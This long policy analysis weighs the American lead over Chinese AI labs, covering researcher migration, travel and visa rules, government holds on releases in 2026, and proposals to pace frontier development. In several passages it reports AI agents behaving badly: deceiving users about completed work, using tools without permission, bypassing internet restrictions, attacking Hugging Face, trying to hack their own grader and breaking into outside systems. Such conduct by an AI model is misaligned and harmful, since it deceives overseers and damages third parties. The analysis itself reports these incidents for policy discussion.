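Qian notes that at the end of 2025 DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount. The gap in researchers is probably smaller, since Anthropic's total presumably includes many people who sell and support its products. Even with so few people, DeepSeek built a model that American government testers placed only eight months behind the frontier, which suggests that a shortage of staff is not what holds Chinese labs back.

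The evidence on pay conflicts. Qian says Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth of what American labs do. Ma says that pay in China is now fairly close to Silicon Valley's, according to the Greek site InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026). A Beijing headhunter quoted in Mint's *China’s best and brightest tech talent is going back to China* says that some of his clients let him match or beat what a candidate earns in America. The most likely explanation is that these figures describe different people. A Chinese company that wants a star from Google has to offer something like Google's pay, while an engineer hired straight from Tsinghua has less bargaining power. At the top of the American market, Meta was offering packages of $100 million in 2025.

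Researchers choose where to work partly for reasons other than money. Those in America have more chips to experiment with, but some who returned to China say they found it hard for Chinese people to reach senior posts in America, or wanted more freedom in their work.

### American visas and access rules

Since 2020 the United States has barred some Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support China's military. Many others have faced long waits to renew visas. Prosecutors also charged some Chinese researchers in cases that often collapsed. In a 2021 survey, 42% of Chinese university researchers said they felt the government had racially profiled them. More recently, the Trump administration has made it harder for companies to hire foreign researchers in general, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers*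 (2026).

The effect of visa restrictions on where researchers work is hard to isolate. Ma and Yang attribute China's rising retention both to these restrictions and to the growth of Chinese AI companies, without separating the two. Retention rose most between 2019 and 2022, from 37% to 57%, when the pandemic had also closed borders. The share of Indian researchers who work in the United States fell too, although the 2020 order applied only to people from China, so there must also be a broader cause.

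The newest rules have probably not affected the data yet, because most of the people in it chose where to study years ago. Applications should change sooner. A Tsinghua official told the Financial Times that about 20% of the university's engineering graduates now apply for American doctorates, down from 50% before the pandemic. Other indicators are mixed. Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain* reports that as many top AI workers now leave the United States as enter it, but its data, from the company Zeki, excludes China. BCG's *Global Talent Mobility Is Slowing and Shifting* (2025) found that America's share of skilled migrants had risen by 2.4 percentage points, but it covers all professions and stops in August 2025.

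Rules about what foreign staff may use can take effect much faster than visa rules. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* explains that this included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. A second letter on 26 June exempted its foreign staff for Mythos 5, and the department lifted the controls four days later.

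That lasted under three weeks, but *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) reports that officials had earlier floated barring foreign employees at all American labs from frontier models. Suppose such a ban took a quarter of a lab's researchers off frontier work and slowed the lab by the same proportion. If Chinese labs kept up their speed, the lab would lose a month and a half of its lead in six months. The loss might be smaller, since the remaining researchers would have more chips each, or larger, if the excluded researchers ran the most important projects.

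Supporters of exclusion worry about espionage, and the theft of Google's files shows that the worry is reasonable. In January 2026 eleven senators asked for a ban on Chinese citizens at the national laboratories. They argued that vetting can't work because Chinese law obliges citizens to help the intelligence services, according to New Kerala's *US Senators Demand Ban on Chinese Citizens at National Labs* (2026). Khawam and Schnabel would rather vet people according to how sensitive their access is. A researcher who handles a model's parameters, for instance, would need closer checks than one who only uses the finished product. This seems better for the private labs, where a blanket ban would remove far more legitimate researchers than spies.

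### Chinese limits on travel

Beijing is also worried about losing people. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission* reports that in March 2025 the government advised AI executives against visiting the United States, and that by May 2026 it required leading staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before going abroad. In September it extended this to the spouses and children of some executives, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026).

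Separate rules that took effect on 15 September let officials stop people from leaving China if they might endanger its technological security. Outlook India's *Why China Is Tightening Exit Rules For Citizens Travelling Abroad* reports that some of the bans can last from six months to three years. Chinese officials said the rules wouldn't disrupt ordinary travel, according to the state-backed Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026).

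It is too early to measure how these limits affect departures. They should keep some senior people in China, but they may also encourage ambitious engineers to leave before they become important enough to need permission. They also make returning to China riskier, because a researcher in California who is considering a job at Alibaba now has to wonder whether the family could leave again.

### Months or a decade

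Qian argues that even a real brain drain would be too slow to change frontier progress during a deliberate slowdown. The numbers support this. If no more Chinese graduates came to the United States, and those already there left at the rate Sheehan and Zhuang found (13 in every 100 over six years), the United States would lose about 14 of the 3,514 researchers in Carnegie's American sample, or 0.4%, in six months. If they left three times as fast, it would lose little more than 1%.

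A famous returnee can matter more than these averages imply, but the effect takes time. Yang founded Moonshot in 2023, and American testers did not judge one of its models the best in China until November 2025.

The main reason to take a longer view is the researchers who never come to the United States. If no researchers arrived for six years, the country would lose only about 5% of its present researchers to departures, but it would also miss six years of newcomers. A student who gives up on an American doctorate this year would have joined a lab in the early 2030s. Noahpinion, an economics blog, warns that the Trump administration could squander America's lead by pushing Chinese talent out, and Ma wants the administration to repeal the 2020 order. Delay in changing that order therefore does harm that hardly shows in the current gap.

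The share of NeurIPS authors working in China rose from 27% to 41% between 2022 and 2025, but the gap between Chinese and American models was no smaller at the end of 2025 than its average of seven months since 2023. The additional researchers may have kept the gap from growing, since Chinese labs were short of chips throughout the period.

If Dan Wang is right that the chip shortage will last another decade, it would start to ease around the time that students now missing from American universities would have been leading American research teams. The United States would then lose its advantages in chips and people at about the same time. This argument is serious, but it assumes that human researchers will still make most discoveries in the 2030s. Anyone who expects AI to take over that work within a few years has much less reason to worry about who is applying for doctorates now.

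## Holding models back before release

A government can take a finished model off the market in an afternoon, as the American government did in June 2026, whereas a shortage of researchers takes years to build up. Such delays affect customers first. If the lab keeps working during the hold, q (the share by which a delay slows the leader) is close to zero, and even a long hold reduces the lead very little. Whether q stays close to zero depends on the terms of the hold and on how much money the lab loses while it waits.

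### A voluntary review

Trump's order of 2 June lets developers give the government a powerful new model for up to 30 days. People have since argued over when the 30 days end and whether a company can refuse.

In the text of the executive order that the White House published, the 30 days run up to the day the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The order doesn't limit how long those partners can have the model to themselves, so a model could spend a month with officials and several more weeks with partners before the public gets it. *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, instead places the 30 days before deployment.

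The order creates no mandatory licence. Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that the administration couldn't lawfully have created one without a statute, and that the courts would quickly have stopped it. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), however, Dean Ball called the order an involuntary licensing regime in practice, and complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a licence.

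Ball's description better fits what happened next, although the government used a different power. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models under the export control rules. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau that administers those rules, later told a House committee that the action had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

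The White House finished the voluntary framework in early August but kept it private. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open-weight models. Semafor found that companies outside the briefing might not volunteer because they knew too little about the rules.

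One reported term would limit employees' access to the model during the review and require the developer to log who used it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took this to mean that a company's own staff might not be able to use its best model freely while officials tested it. Labs increasingly use their models to write code and run experiments, so such a rule would slow research as well as sales, which matters a great deal for the lead. If research slowed by a tenth, the developer would lose three days of progress during a 30-day review. Nobody outside the briefings knows how strict the limit is.

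### From 12 June to 9 July

On 12 June, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter from the Commerce Department. Such letters tell a specific company that it needs a licence for particular exports. This one covered access by any foreigner, so Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all its customers. It had started selling Fable 5 only that week.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way round the model's safeguards, which consisted essentially of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt" new releases. Anthropic has an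 interest in playing the problem down, but it also said that the government should have the power to block unsafe models through a process set out in law.

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 within days of the order. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, dates the release to the day after the order, while American government testers date it to 16 June. The dates may differ because Zhipu sold access to the model before it published the weights. On either date, the suspension can't have helped Zhipu build the model, because training a frontier-scale model takes more than four days.

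On 25 June, Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6. It was the first time the American government had made such a request before a launch. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it gave access to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote that this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default".

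The Commerce Department eased its controls on Mythos 5 the same day, so that selected partners could use it again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Customers had been without Fable 5 for 19 days.

GPT-5.6 took a little longer. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined it while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. After Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the government had given OpenAI permission to release the model, a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted." OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July, 13 days after the limited preview began. Sam Altman said the company had made "many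 changes" after talking to officials, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), so the government seems to have gained some changes from the delay.

### The release that OpenAI cancelled

In September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra without being asked. It had planned to launch the model in October. On 28 September its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

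Astra was better than earlier models at finishing long tasks but more deceptive about what it had done. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that it also used outside tools without asking the user first. Jain described a trade-off in which a model that always stays within its instructions may give up at the first obstacle, while one trained to persist may go further than the user allowed (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026)).

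OpenAI cancelled the launch but kept the underlying model for further training, so it did not lose the work behind it. It had separately paused training on its most capable models after an agent bypassed its internet restrictions, and that pause did slow development. OpenAI's own tests held up the cancelled release, so this case does not support blaming delay on regulators. Anthropic launched its new model Sonnet 5.5 on the same day as the cancellation, which suggests that a company can lose a lot commercially by being careful alone.

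### What 19 days could change

The events of June are the closest thing to an experiment on delayed release. For 19 days, customers could not buy the best public American model, and for the last few of those days, OpenAI's newest model was also unavailable to most people.

The effect on capability must have been tiny. At its usual pace, the top score on Epoch AI's index rises by 0.7 points in 19 days, too little for Epoch to rank one model above another. Even if Anthropic had stopped all research for those 19 days while its rivals kept their pace, it would have lost only 0.6 months, and it did not stop. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* says the controls may have delayed the use of Fable inside the company, but not the development of new models.

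The index data show no sign of a lasting change either. In June, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 56 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 55 for GPT-5.5, the best American models still available to the public. By late November, the gap between the best American and Chinese models was 18 points. Some of that gap comes from new tests in the index, but it is still hard to reconcile with the idea that the United States gave up its lead in June.

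The effect on customers is harder to determine. The best public data come from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among hundreds of models. Its traffic grew from about 24 trillion tokens in the first week of June to 32 trillion in the last, while Anthropic's share fell and Zhipu's rose. This could equally be an effect of the suspension or of Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which was new, good and cheap. Chinese models had also been gaining share on OpenRouter since late 2025, and Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) attributes the surge in June to companies trying to cut their AI bills.

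Token counts are also a poor measure of spending. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic handled only about 12% of the tokens on OpenRouter but received roughly half of the spending. Customers evidently kept paying high prices for its models after the suspension. The figures don't show how many large companies decided that summer to keep a second supplier, because such companies mostly buy directly from a developer.

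The biggest change was in how people perceived the American lead. GLM-5.2 impressed prominent people in Silicon Valley just as Americans were arguing over whether they could use their own best models. The security researcher Alex Stamos called it "arrogant and foolish" to assume that American models were the best, since China might have better ones it had not released (Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*). David Sacks warned that Washington was abandoning its winning strategy "at our peril". After Moonshot and Alibaba released new models in July, Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". Around that time, government testers estimated the lead at four to eight months.

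The episode was too short to show what a six-month delay, or a 30-day review of every new model, would do. It probably didn't change any training runs, and a large customer may take longer than 19 days to approve a new supplier. There is no comparison case in which Fable 5 stayed on sale in the United States, and GLM-5.2 arrived so soon after the order that their effects can't be separated. The events of June are therefore weak evidence both for the view that release delays are harmless and for predictions of disaster.

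China has tried longer delays. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says in ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment* that Chinese companies held back models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote their first rules for generative AI, and that this slowed things down. Chinese models still caught up with GPT-4 in May 2024. This is weak evidence that a country can recover from such a delay, because Chinese labs were following a leader whose models they could study.

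### Fewer models to learn from

ChinaTalk argues that release delays would probably sustain the true American lead and might widen it. The true lead is the gap between the best models each country's labs have built, whether or not the public can use them. Chinese labs can't distil a model that nobody outside its developer can query, and a rival that hasn't seen a new ability doesn't know it is worth pursuing.

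A rough calculation shows how much difference holding models back could make. If the public gap is 6.5 months and, as ChinaTalk estimates, American labs already use their models for two months before release, Chinese labs match a model 8.5 months after an American lab finishes it. ChinaTalk thinks that following American labs saves them about seven months, so on their own they would need about 15.5. The table compares two extremes. In one, Chinese labs can't start to catch up until the new model is public, unless their own research gets there first. In the other, they would match it at the same time regardless of what the Americans released.

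| Extra time before release | True lead if Chinese labs need the released model | Public gap | True lead if they don't need it | Public gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 months | 6.5 months | 8.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 1 month | 9.5 | 6.5 | 8.5 | 5.5 |
| 6 months | 14.5 | 6.5 | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| 12 months | 15.5 | 1.5 | 8.5 | China releases first, by 5.5 months |

The true lead doesn't shrink in any row. Reality must lie between the extremes, because Chinese labs can go on learning from older American models and published research. The calculation also assumes that American research continues at the same pace and that every leading American lab waits. If one lab releases a model of similar quality, Chinese labs can learn from that model, and the other labs gain nothing by waiting. The White House framework has this weakness because it leaves out open-weight models, which are the easiest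 to study.

In the right-hand columns, a six-month hold cuts the public gap from 6.5 months to two weeks, even though American research does not slow. Charts based on release dates would show the whole delay as lost lead, and politicians would probably take them as proof that the reviews were letting China win.

Anthropic's models show how much China's estimated lag already depends on the date it is counted from. According to scaling01's forecast, a Chinese model will match Mythos Preview around 7 March 2027. ChinaTalk mentions a similar forecast of February 2027 from the think tank IAPS, and a Zhipu co-founder's boast that it would happen before the end of 2026. If scaling01 is right, the lag will be 11 months from Mythos Preview's announcement, but more than 12 from the day Anthropic's staff began using it. It will be just under nine months from the week in June when the public could first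 buy Fable 5, which has about the same score, and a little over eight from 1 July, when Fable 5 became available again.

Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, proposes that the American military have exclusive use of important new models for a period before rivals can distil them. Semafor's *Kimi K3 threatens AI business models* (2026) describes a more extreme possibility, in which the labs never release their best models and instead use them to build their own software businesses. That would end distillation, but it would also give a few companies an enormous advantage over everyone else.

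### What the wait costs

The main reason to doubt that research would keep its pace is money. Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), points out that developers recover much of the cost of a frontier model in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and prices fall. Every week of delay shortens that period.

The Institute for Progress's rate of 3.25 months of lead lost for each halving of compute gives a rough estimate of the damage, assuming that a lab's spending on compute falls in proportion to its sales. Nineteen days with no sales would cut a year's compute by about 5%, which is worth roughly a week of lead. Anthropic must have lost less than that, because its other models stayed on sale. A review of every model would do more damage. If a lab earns nearly all its money in the four months after a release and loses one of those months, it has a quarter less to spend, and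 its lead shrinks by about 1.3 months.

This is close to a worst case. If all the leading labs wait equally long, competing models also arrive later, and the profitable months are postponed instead of lost. ChinaTalk also notes that the money American labs lost wouldn't necessarily go to Chinese labs. In June, a customer who couldn't get Fable 5 could still buy Opus 4.8 from the same company, and it scored higher than GLM-5.2.

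But investors look further ahead than one quarter. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky told Axios that the June restrictions were "hugely bearish" for the labs, whose valuations depend on selling their best products. Ball makes a related point about data centres, which companies build assuming they can serve the whole world. A lab that raises less money buys fewer chips, which could do more harm than the lost sales, though nobody has measured this effect.

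Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, told Axios that American labs improve so quickly partly because they are constantly trying to leapfrog one another. If reviews weakened that competition, research could slow even in a well-funded lab.

Some customers may leave for good. RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, warned that limits on release could help Chinese companies sell abroad. Open-weight models are particularly attractive because the US government cannot switch off a model that a company runs on its own computers. GLM-5.2 was also far cheaper, at $4.40 per million output tokens compared with $30 for OpenAI's largest GPT-5.6 model. Nolan reports some disagreement about whom the framework helps. Open-weight developers escape the review, but some of them fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval.

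The events of June showed other countries that their access to American models can end suddenly. The Commerce Department's letter covered every foreigner, including citizens of close allies. Axios reported in August that it was still unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* discusses the episode from India as a question of sovereignty over AI. If an ally decides it needs its own models, or Chinese ones, the American position weakens in a way that capability indexes don't measure.

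OpenAI complained that restrictions keep the best tools from people who defend computer networks. One security researcher told Axios that he studies frontier models to learn what attackers will soon be able to do, and that losing access would make this harder to anticipate. The order's use of trusted partners is meant to address this by giving selected defenders a head start over attackers. This works well for organizations on the list, such as a large bank, but a small hospital left off it gets no benefit. The loss may also be smaller than it sounds since, according to Axios, researchers can already find many of the same software flaws without Mythos.

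AI Futures Notes objects to release delays on safety grounds. Its author worries most about a lab using a model in-house to automate its research, because a badly behaved model could shape its successors before anyone outside the lab had seen it. Delaying release does not reduce that risk, and it makes it harder for outsiders to notice how capable AI has become. The author concedes that public release helps rivals, who can distill the model and use it for their own research, and calls this plausibly the biggest drawback. He tentatively advises against delaying public release without also slowing development and use inside the lab.

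## Slowing development on purpose

A lab that holds back a finished model can continue its research. In 2026, people inside the labs began asking for slower research as well. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown. They said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

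### Amodei's plan

Amodei (2026) took up the demand in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using AI to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, without being asked, and had tried to hack the program that graded their work. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

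He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need a waiver from antitrust law to do it, as The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* explains.
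3. The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China's.

*AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Amodei thinks governments could agree to ban some dangerous uses of AI, and perhaps to test models for acute risks. He thinks a broad limit on the speed of development would be much harder to achieve, because a country that broke it could gain so much.

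Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. He says researchers would learn a great deal from today's models, and that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

### How much time the lead can buy

Amodei also says that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead. The best public estimate of that lead is six to seven months, much less than a year or two.

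When the leader slows down, it gives up T × q months of progress and reaches any dangerous level that many months later. By the earlier formula, it loses only T × q × (1 − s) months of lead, because a share s of the follower's progress depends on the leader's. The time gained is therefore the lead lost divided by (1 − s).

| Lead given up | Time gained if s = 0 | s = 0.25 | s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
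| 4.5 months (keeping two in hand) | 4.5 months | 6 months | 9 months |
| 6.5 months (the whole public lead) | 6.5 | 8.7 | 13 |
| 8.5 months (adding two for unreleased models) | 8.5 | 11.3 | 17 |

The United States could gain a year on its own only if it gave up nearly its whole lead and if close to half of Chinese labs' speed came from American progress. It could not gain two years under any of these assumptions. The right-hand column is also optimistic for a short slowdown, since Chinese labs could keep learning from existing models for some months.

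Amodei's plan therefore depends on a longer lead or on China's agreement. According to Kumari, he thinks chip controls, better security and a crackdown on smuggling could widen the lead over the next three to five years. But he fears catastrophic damage within about a year, so most of the extra lead might come too late for the slowdown he wants now.

### What Anthropic has done so far

A single company has even less room to slow down than a country does. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wrote in his second essay that American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If one lab slows down alone, another American lab will probably overtake it before a Chinese one does, which is why Amodei wants the democracies' companies to move together.

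In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but asks for laws that would slow it. Under his proposal, regulators could block a model's training, internal use or release if it passed a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety. He prefers this to a cap on compute but gives no values for the thresholds. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises the proposal in Spanish.

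Amodei also wants a speed limit on self-improvement. A lab that had trained a much more capable model would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work. Researchers would use the older model during the wait, so the progress lost depends on how much better the new one is. If the new model made research 20% faster, the lab would lose about 15 days of progress over a 90-day wait. If it doubled the speed, the lab would lose 45 days. The rule would therefore slow a lab most when self-improvement is strong, which is also when he thinks the rule matters most.

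Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. It has also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (making the model's aims and behaviour match what its developers intend). Diario TI reports that dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work, and that the company has found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. This is some evidence that Anthropic is making use of the time, though all of it comes from the company itself.

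Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't audit the delay, because they never saw the original start date and won't see the day pre-training begins. The delay is probably real, though, because the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The same article quotes Amodei saying, without giving a figure, that Anthropic likely lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" through an earlier decision to hold back Mythos.

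Embedded evaluators are meant to solve the problem of trust. But Mowshowitz says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs have so far not given them full employee-like access, because the labs want to protect their trade secrets.

### OpenAI's limit on perplexity

OpenAI has proposed a different kind of limit, based on how well a model predicts text. During pre-training, a model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Perplexity measures how good these predictions are. A model that always gave the correct word a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10, as though it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better, and developers usually track its logarithm, called the loss.

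In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures back to GPT-3.5. He suggested that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him as saying that publishing the figures showed competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but that the urgent need for shared safety measures outweighed this.

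On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made the idea company policy in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and society could relax those limits as safeguards improve. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the conditions for passing the first threshold would focus on monitorability, meaning how easily people can follow what a model is doing. OpenAI also complained that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards.

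Four days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to collaborate. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he warned that loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning done after pre-training. The table gives some of his figures for OpenAI's models, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026). The capability scores are from Anthropic's in-house version of Epoch's index.

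| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was much more capable. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but the 22-point capability gap between them equals about a year and a half of progress at the frontier's usual pace.

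Kaplan also fears that a limit on pre-training would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of doing the intended task. He would add tests of finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, auditors embedded in labs and a waiting period before a lab uses a new model to build the next one.

Pachocki himself had acknowledged the problem with reinforcement learning and the difficulty of comparing figures across labs. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a limit would be good but weaker than other forms of pacing. They point out that a lab could game it, since somebody could surely build a very capable model that never used the letter Z, and such a model would presumably do badly at predicting ordinary text.

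American labs would reach a ceiling of this kind first and have to wait there, while Chinese labs could keep improving until they reached it too. If American progress stopped completely at the ceiling, the lead could shrink by up to a month every month. However, American labs could still make progress through reinforcement learning, which the ceiling doesn't cover. This would protect their lead, but it would also weaken the limit as a safety measure.

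### What a compute advantage is worth

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States has a large enough lead to slow down because its main advantage is compute. He thinks the country's lead in compute is worth years, while its lead in research is only a few months.

By his estimate, a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and this may let it do research about 1.9 times as fast. The speed rises more slowly than the compute because research is hard to split up. A lab that runs ten experiments at once learns less than ten times as much as from one, since the result of one experiment often decides which to run next. His figures fit a simple rule:

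Research speed = (compute ratio)^0.5

The square root of 3.5 is about 1.9. The table applies the rule to an American lab that uses only part of its compute to improve its models and the rest for safety and security.

| Share of compute used to improve models | Compute relative to the Chinese lab | Research speed relative to it | Change in lead over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.5 | 1.9 | +10 months |
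| 57% | 2 | 1.4 | +5 months |
| 29% | 1 | 1 | none |
| 14% | 0.5 | 0.7 | −3.5 months |

If the rule holds, an American lab could move more than two-thirds of its compute to other work and still keep pace.

But the American lead has averaged about seven months since 2023 and hasn't grown steadily, let alone by ten months a year. The most likely reason is that following helps Chinese labs enough to keep up with rivals who do research almost twice as fast. The rule leaves this help out. If an American lab cut its research compute to 29%, a Chinese lab could still copy work the Americans had already done, and for a time would move faster than its own chips would otherwise allow. The lead would shrink until there was little left to copy.

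ChinaTalk reaches a similar conclusion from a different argument. It estimates that limits on compute, or on using AI to automate research, would erase a sizable part of the US lead, but probably not all of it. If so, the United States could regulate its labs without first reaching an agreement with Beijing.

ChinaTalk relies partly on the Institute for Progress's rate, under which halving a lab's compute sets it back 3.25 months once. By Parrack's rule, halving compute cuts research speed by 29%, so the lab loses 3.5 months in the first year and another 3.5 in the second. The two methods give similar losses for a one-year slowdown, but Parrack's gives about twice the loss for a two-year one. The steady gap between leader and follower fits a one-off loss better, because a lasting difference in speed should have widened it, but large gains from following the leader could have offset that effect.

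### Three ways the advantage could disappear

Parrack considers what would happen if China pooled its compute and the United States couldn't. He puts America's compute at nine times China's and says that if China spent half of its compute on research, each American frontier lab could match it with a small fraction of its own. The fraction depends on the lab's size. Half of China's compute equals about 5.6% of America's, so a lab with a fifth of American compute would need 28% of its chips to match that, and a lab with a tenth would need 56%. The smaller lab would have much less left for safety. Several labs could share the work, but competition law makes that difficult without the government's help.

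Export controls could also fail during the slowdown. The Institute for Progress estimates that unlimited sales of Nvidia's H200 chips might cut America's advantage in newly made compute to as little as 1.2 to one. Under Parrack's rule, a lab with 1.2 times its rival's compute does research only about 10% faster, so it would have almost no room to slow down.

The last danger on his list is that the United States loses its lead by accident. The published gap can be wrong by two months, and during a slowdown it would understate how fast the real gap was shrinking. By Parrack's figures, an American lab that found itself three months behind could return to full speed and catch up in less than four months. But the rule assumes that both sides have equally capable AI. If the Chinese lab's models were so much better that they nearly doubled the speed of its research, they would cancel out the whole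 American compute advantage.

### Accidents also cost time

Rushing development can also cause delays. Parrack estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. Besides attacking Hugging Face, the company's agents took over a German software wiki and used it as a message board, and got into a non-public portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. It says its September pause in training came at a "real competitive cost".

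Parrack concludes that a steadier pace might get a lab as far as rushing would, or even further. Long pauses after accidents would certainly cancel out some of what a lab gained by hurrying. But nobody has shown that slower labs have fewer accidents, and Anthropic has reported incidents similar to OpenAI's, though less serious. Better containment might have prevented some of OpenAI's incidents without any slowdown.

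Parrack's argument about theft is stronger. If a Chinese spy could steal a finished American model, the United States could lose its lead almost immediately, and he cites RAND research showing that frontier labs are not on track to keep out a determined state. A month spent securing a model may therefore protect more of the lead than it uses up.

### Slowing down only if research becomes automatic

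The Institute for Progress proposes a conditional version of pacing that would not require anyone to slow down today. The government would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. If a lab crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff from that work to safety research or to helping people use existing models.

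This could satisfy people who disagree about the future, because someone who thinks AI will never automate research loses nothing by accepting a limit that would apply only if it did. The hard part is choosing the threshold and noticing when a lab has crossed it. The institute wants Congress to give CAISI, the government's testing centre, at least $84 million a year for this and other work.

The evidence that such a threshold is near is mixed. The length of software tasks that AI can complete has been doubling about every seven months. In August, the institute wrote that Anthropic's own tests showed its Mythos models on a faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent scores showed no speed-up. Larsen and colleagues see a remarkable acceleration over the past year or so in the loss figures that OpenAI published in November. Those figures cover only pre-training, so they don't prove that finished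 models are improving faster, or that AI is the cause.

### When a small lead could become decisive

Self-improvement is also the best argument against slowing down. Suppose that AI doubles the speed of research once it passes a certain level, and that an American lab gets there six months before its Chinese rival. Over those six months the American lab makes twelve months of progress at the old speed while the rival makes six, so its lead grows from six months to twelve. If the American lab had earlier given up three months of its lead, it would end up with a lead of only six. Each month given up beforehand shrinks the later lead by two months, or by ten if AI made research ten times faster.

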